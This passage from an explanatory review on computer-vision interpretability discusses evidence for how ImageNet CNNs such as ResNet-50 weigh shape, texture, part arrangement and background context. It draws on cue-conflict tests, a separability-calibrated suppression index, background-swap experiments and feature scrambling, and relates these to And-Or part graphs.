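Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the repainted pictures are poor evidence. When they let ImageNet networks choose among all 1,000 classes instead of the 16 categories, the average network's top choice matched the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. They built a replacement test with separate, cleaner pictures of shapes and textures, and scored networks by how high the correct label ranked. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture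 was 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the repainted pictures. But they picked categories that people can recognize easily from shape alone or from texture alone, so the new score shows that ResNet-50 can use either clue when it is clear, and is weaker evidence of which one it uses for an ordinary picture of a sheep.

The most direct reply to Burgert and colleagues is *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* by Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026). If shuffling destroys more information than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further even in a network that relies equally on both. Jiang and colleagues estimate the damage from a fixed set of hand-designed image features. They divide the spread between categories by the spread within them to get a separability $J$, and compute

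$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

If an alteration lowers $J$ from 2 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from a distortion that bends the picture like a rubber sheet. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all.

The two groups' different filters probably account for some of their disagreement. Burgert and colleagues found that the ordinary blur Jiang and colleagues chose preserves less shape than the edge-keeping filter (0.66 against 0.80, where 1 means untouched). Matching the total damage doesn't correct for this, since the blurred pictures may have lost shape as well as texture. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and features they tested.

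The reply hardly affects the question of arrangement, whichever side is right about texture. Bending a picture like a rubber sheet moves an eye without putting it below the mouth, so most parts keep their neighbours. The evidence on moving large pieces comes from the silhouettes, the texture-synthesis images and the 3 by 3 shuffle. Older convolutional networks kept most of their accuracy in all three. They lost some, so arrangement probably contributes, but there is little evidence that it contributes as much as it does to a part graph's score.

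### Fingers, pasture and other context

A part graph can also omit things that affect the network's answer. Brendel and Bethge found that the image patches that gave a BagNet the most evidence for "tench", a large freshwater fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. People who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera. A graph of the fish's head, fins and tail could locate all of these parts correctly and still omit the fingers.

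In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut out objects and pasted them onto other photographs to measure how backgrounds affect a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and vehicles.

| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% |

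The misleading background itself caused a drop of 6.0 points, the difference between the last two rows. For other networks trained on ImageNet, this drop was as high as 13.6 points. The larger drop between the first two rows came mostly from the cutting and pasting, so an experiment that moves parts needs the same kind of control.

Background mattered more to networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on only the nine categories. For about 35% of the photographs, these networks needed the background to classify the image correctly. How much a graph leaves out therefore depends on the training task as well as on the object. This problem may affect the graphs on VGG-16 less, because Zhang and colleagues used cropped photographs and allowed some context close to the part. But a graph of a sheep's head has no node for the field of grass around the sheep, even if the classifier's score depends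 on the grass.

### Finding parts with information the classifier ignores

A spatial model can still help to find parts, whether or not the classifier uses their arrangement. A sheep's head is at the end of its neck, so the neck's position helps to locate the head, much as visible parts helped the voting scheme of Wang and colleagues to find hidden wheels.

Experiments also support adding spatial structure to a frozen network. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks with receptive fields of limited size, removed their final classification layers and froze the rest. They then trained a second network on the frozen feature maps, either with the features in their true layout or with their positions changed by a fixed scrambling. Because the scrambling came after the first network had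 computed the features, it didn't cut through any object parts.

For hand-drawn sketches, the second network raised accuracy considerably when the first had small receptive fields, and scrambling the layout removed much of the gain. A control network that couldn't combine neighbouring positions raised accuracy only slightly, so the extra layers alone don't explain the result. The frozen features contained useful spatial information that the original classifier had averaged away. For ImageNet and a set of animal photographs, the true layout gave only a small gain, which disappeared with scrambling. This fits other evidence that arrangement matters less when texture and colour are available.

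The offsets in an And-Or graph can be accurate and useful for finding parts even if the network hasn't learned to use them. One could measure how far the graph and the classifier agree by moving parts in many photographs and comparing how much each one's score falls. Zhang and colleagues' papers on the And-Or and explanatory graphs don't report this comparison.
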